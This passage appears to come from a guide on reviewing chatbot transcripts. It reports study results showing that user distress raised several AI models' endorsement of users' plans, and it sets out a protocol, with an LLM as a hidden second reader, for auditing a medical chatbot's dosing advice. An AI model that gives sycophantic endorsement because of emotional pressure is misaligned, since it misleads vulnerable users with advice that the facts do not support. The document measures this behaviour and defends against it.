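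Endorsement averaged 12.2 with a single message, 18.6 with several unemotional ones and 31.5 with distress. The difference between one message and several could be chance, so the length of the conversation doesn't seem to explain the further rise with distress. Distress raised endorsement significantly in five of the six models. The largest increase, 22.6 points, was in Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the more expensive models. Endorsement didn't change significantly in Claude Opus 4.8, but it rose by 14.8 points in Claude Sonnet 4.6, from the same company. A manager therefore can't rely on price or maker to choose a model that distress won't sway. All of these models now have successors, so the test needs repeating on whichever model the team plans to use.

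The models in this experiment were advising users, and neither study directly tested a model as a second reader judging someone else's conversation. It is safest to assume that distress in a transcript could shift a model's verdict. The team can check by running the model on each transcript with and without the emotional passages. If the verdict changes, a person should look at why. Running the model repeatedly on the same version of a transcript is no substitute, because it amounts to asking one reader the same question many times.

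In Shin and colleagues' study, technical limits at first cut some replies short or left them empty. This made two flagship models appear robust, but they looked the most vulnerable of the flagships once the researchers collected the replies again. A review team should confirm that its second reader received the whole transcript and returned a complete answer. It should also keep the model's verdict hidden until the human reviewers have recorded theirs, since they might follow it even when it is wrong, as Marusich and colleagues' participants sometimes did.

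### One protocol for 200 transcripts

Suppose a team has 200 conversations from a medical chatbot and five reviewers. The criterion is whether the chatbot recommended more than the published maximum dose.

1. The manager writes down the criterion, the source for the limits and the rule for failing a transcript, then tries them out on ten transcripts from an older batch.
2. Someone who won't vote folds away the passages that have no bearing on the dose, without rewording anything. Any upsetting images get a blur that lifts when the reviewer hovers over them.
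3. Software assigns each transcript to two reviewers who took no part in the conversation, and shuffles the order. One reads from start to finish. The other starts with the advice about doses, records the findings and then opens the rest.
4. Both reviewers quote the highest recommended dose, note anything about the patient that changes the limit, and only then enter a pass or fail. Any unease that doesn't fit the criterion goes in a separate box.
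5. Each reviewer has 80 transcripts. At six minutes each, that makes eight hours, which the manager divides into four sessions on different days, with a break halfway through each.
6. A language model fills in the same form twice for each transcript, once with the folded passages and once without. The reviewers don't see its answers.
7. The next day, an adjudicator checks every transcript that a reviewer or the model has flagged, along with any on which the model's two answers differ. The group discusses only those that the quotations and the published limit can't settle.

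If 20 of the transcripts are faulty, and each reviewer performs as the panel in the audit example did on emotional answers, a single reader would catch 13. Two independent readers would catch about 18 and wrongly flag about 28 of the 180 sound ones. The adjudicator would then have about 45 transcripts to check, plus any that only the model flagged. At ten minutes each, those 45 would take about seven and a half hours.

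Reviewers are assigned to the two reading orders at random, so comparing the orders also serves as a small experiment on whether folding helps. One batch contains far too few faulty transcripts to answer this, but the manager can pool the results of many batches.

This protocol works for checking a dose limit because feelings contribute so little to that judgment. It would work badly if the criterion were whether the chatbot treated distressed users safely. One of Shin and colleagues' invented users says of a plan to become a writer, "If I don't grab onto this, I really don't think I can hold on." A breezy "Go for it!" is a much worse reply to that person than to someone idly considering a change of career, but a reader who couldn't see the user's despair could judge the two replies to be equally good. The form would also miss pressure that builds slowly over forty turns without any single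 line worth quoting, and the adjudicator would never see it unless somebody had used the box for unease.

For a criterion like that, both reviewers and the language model should read the whole conversation in order, and at least one reviewer should know the kind of user involved. Their verdicts will then depend partly on how movingly the user writes, so two users in equal danger may get different verdicts because one describes the danger better.
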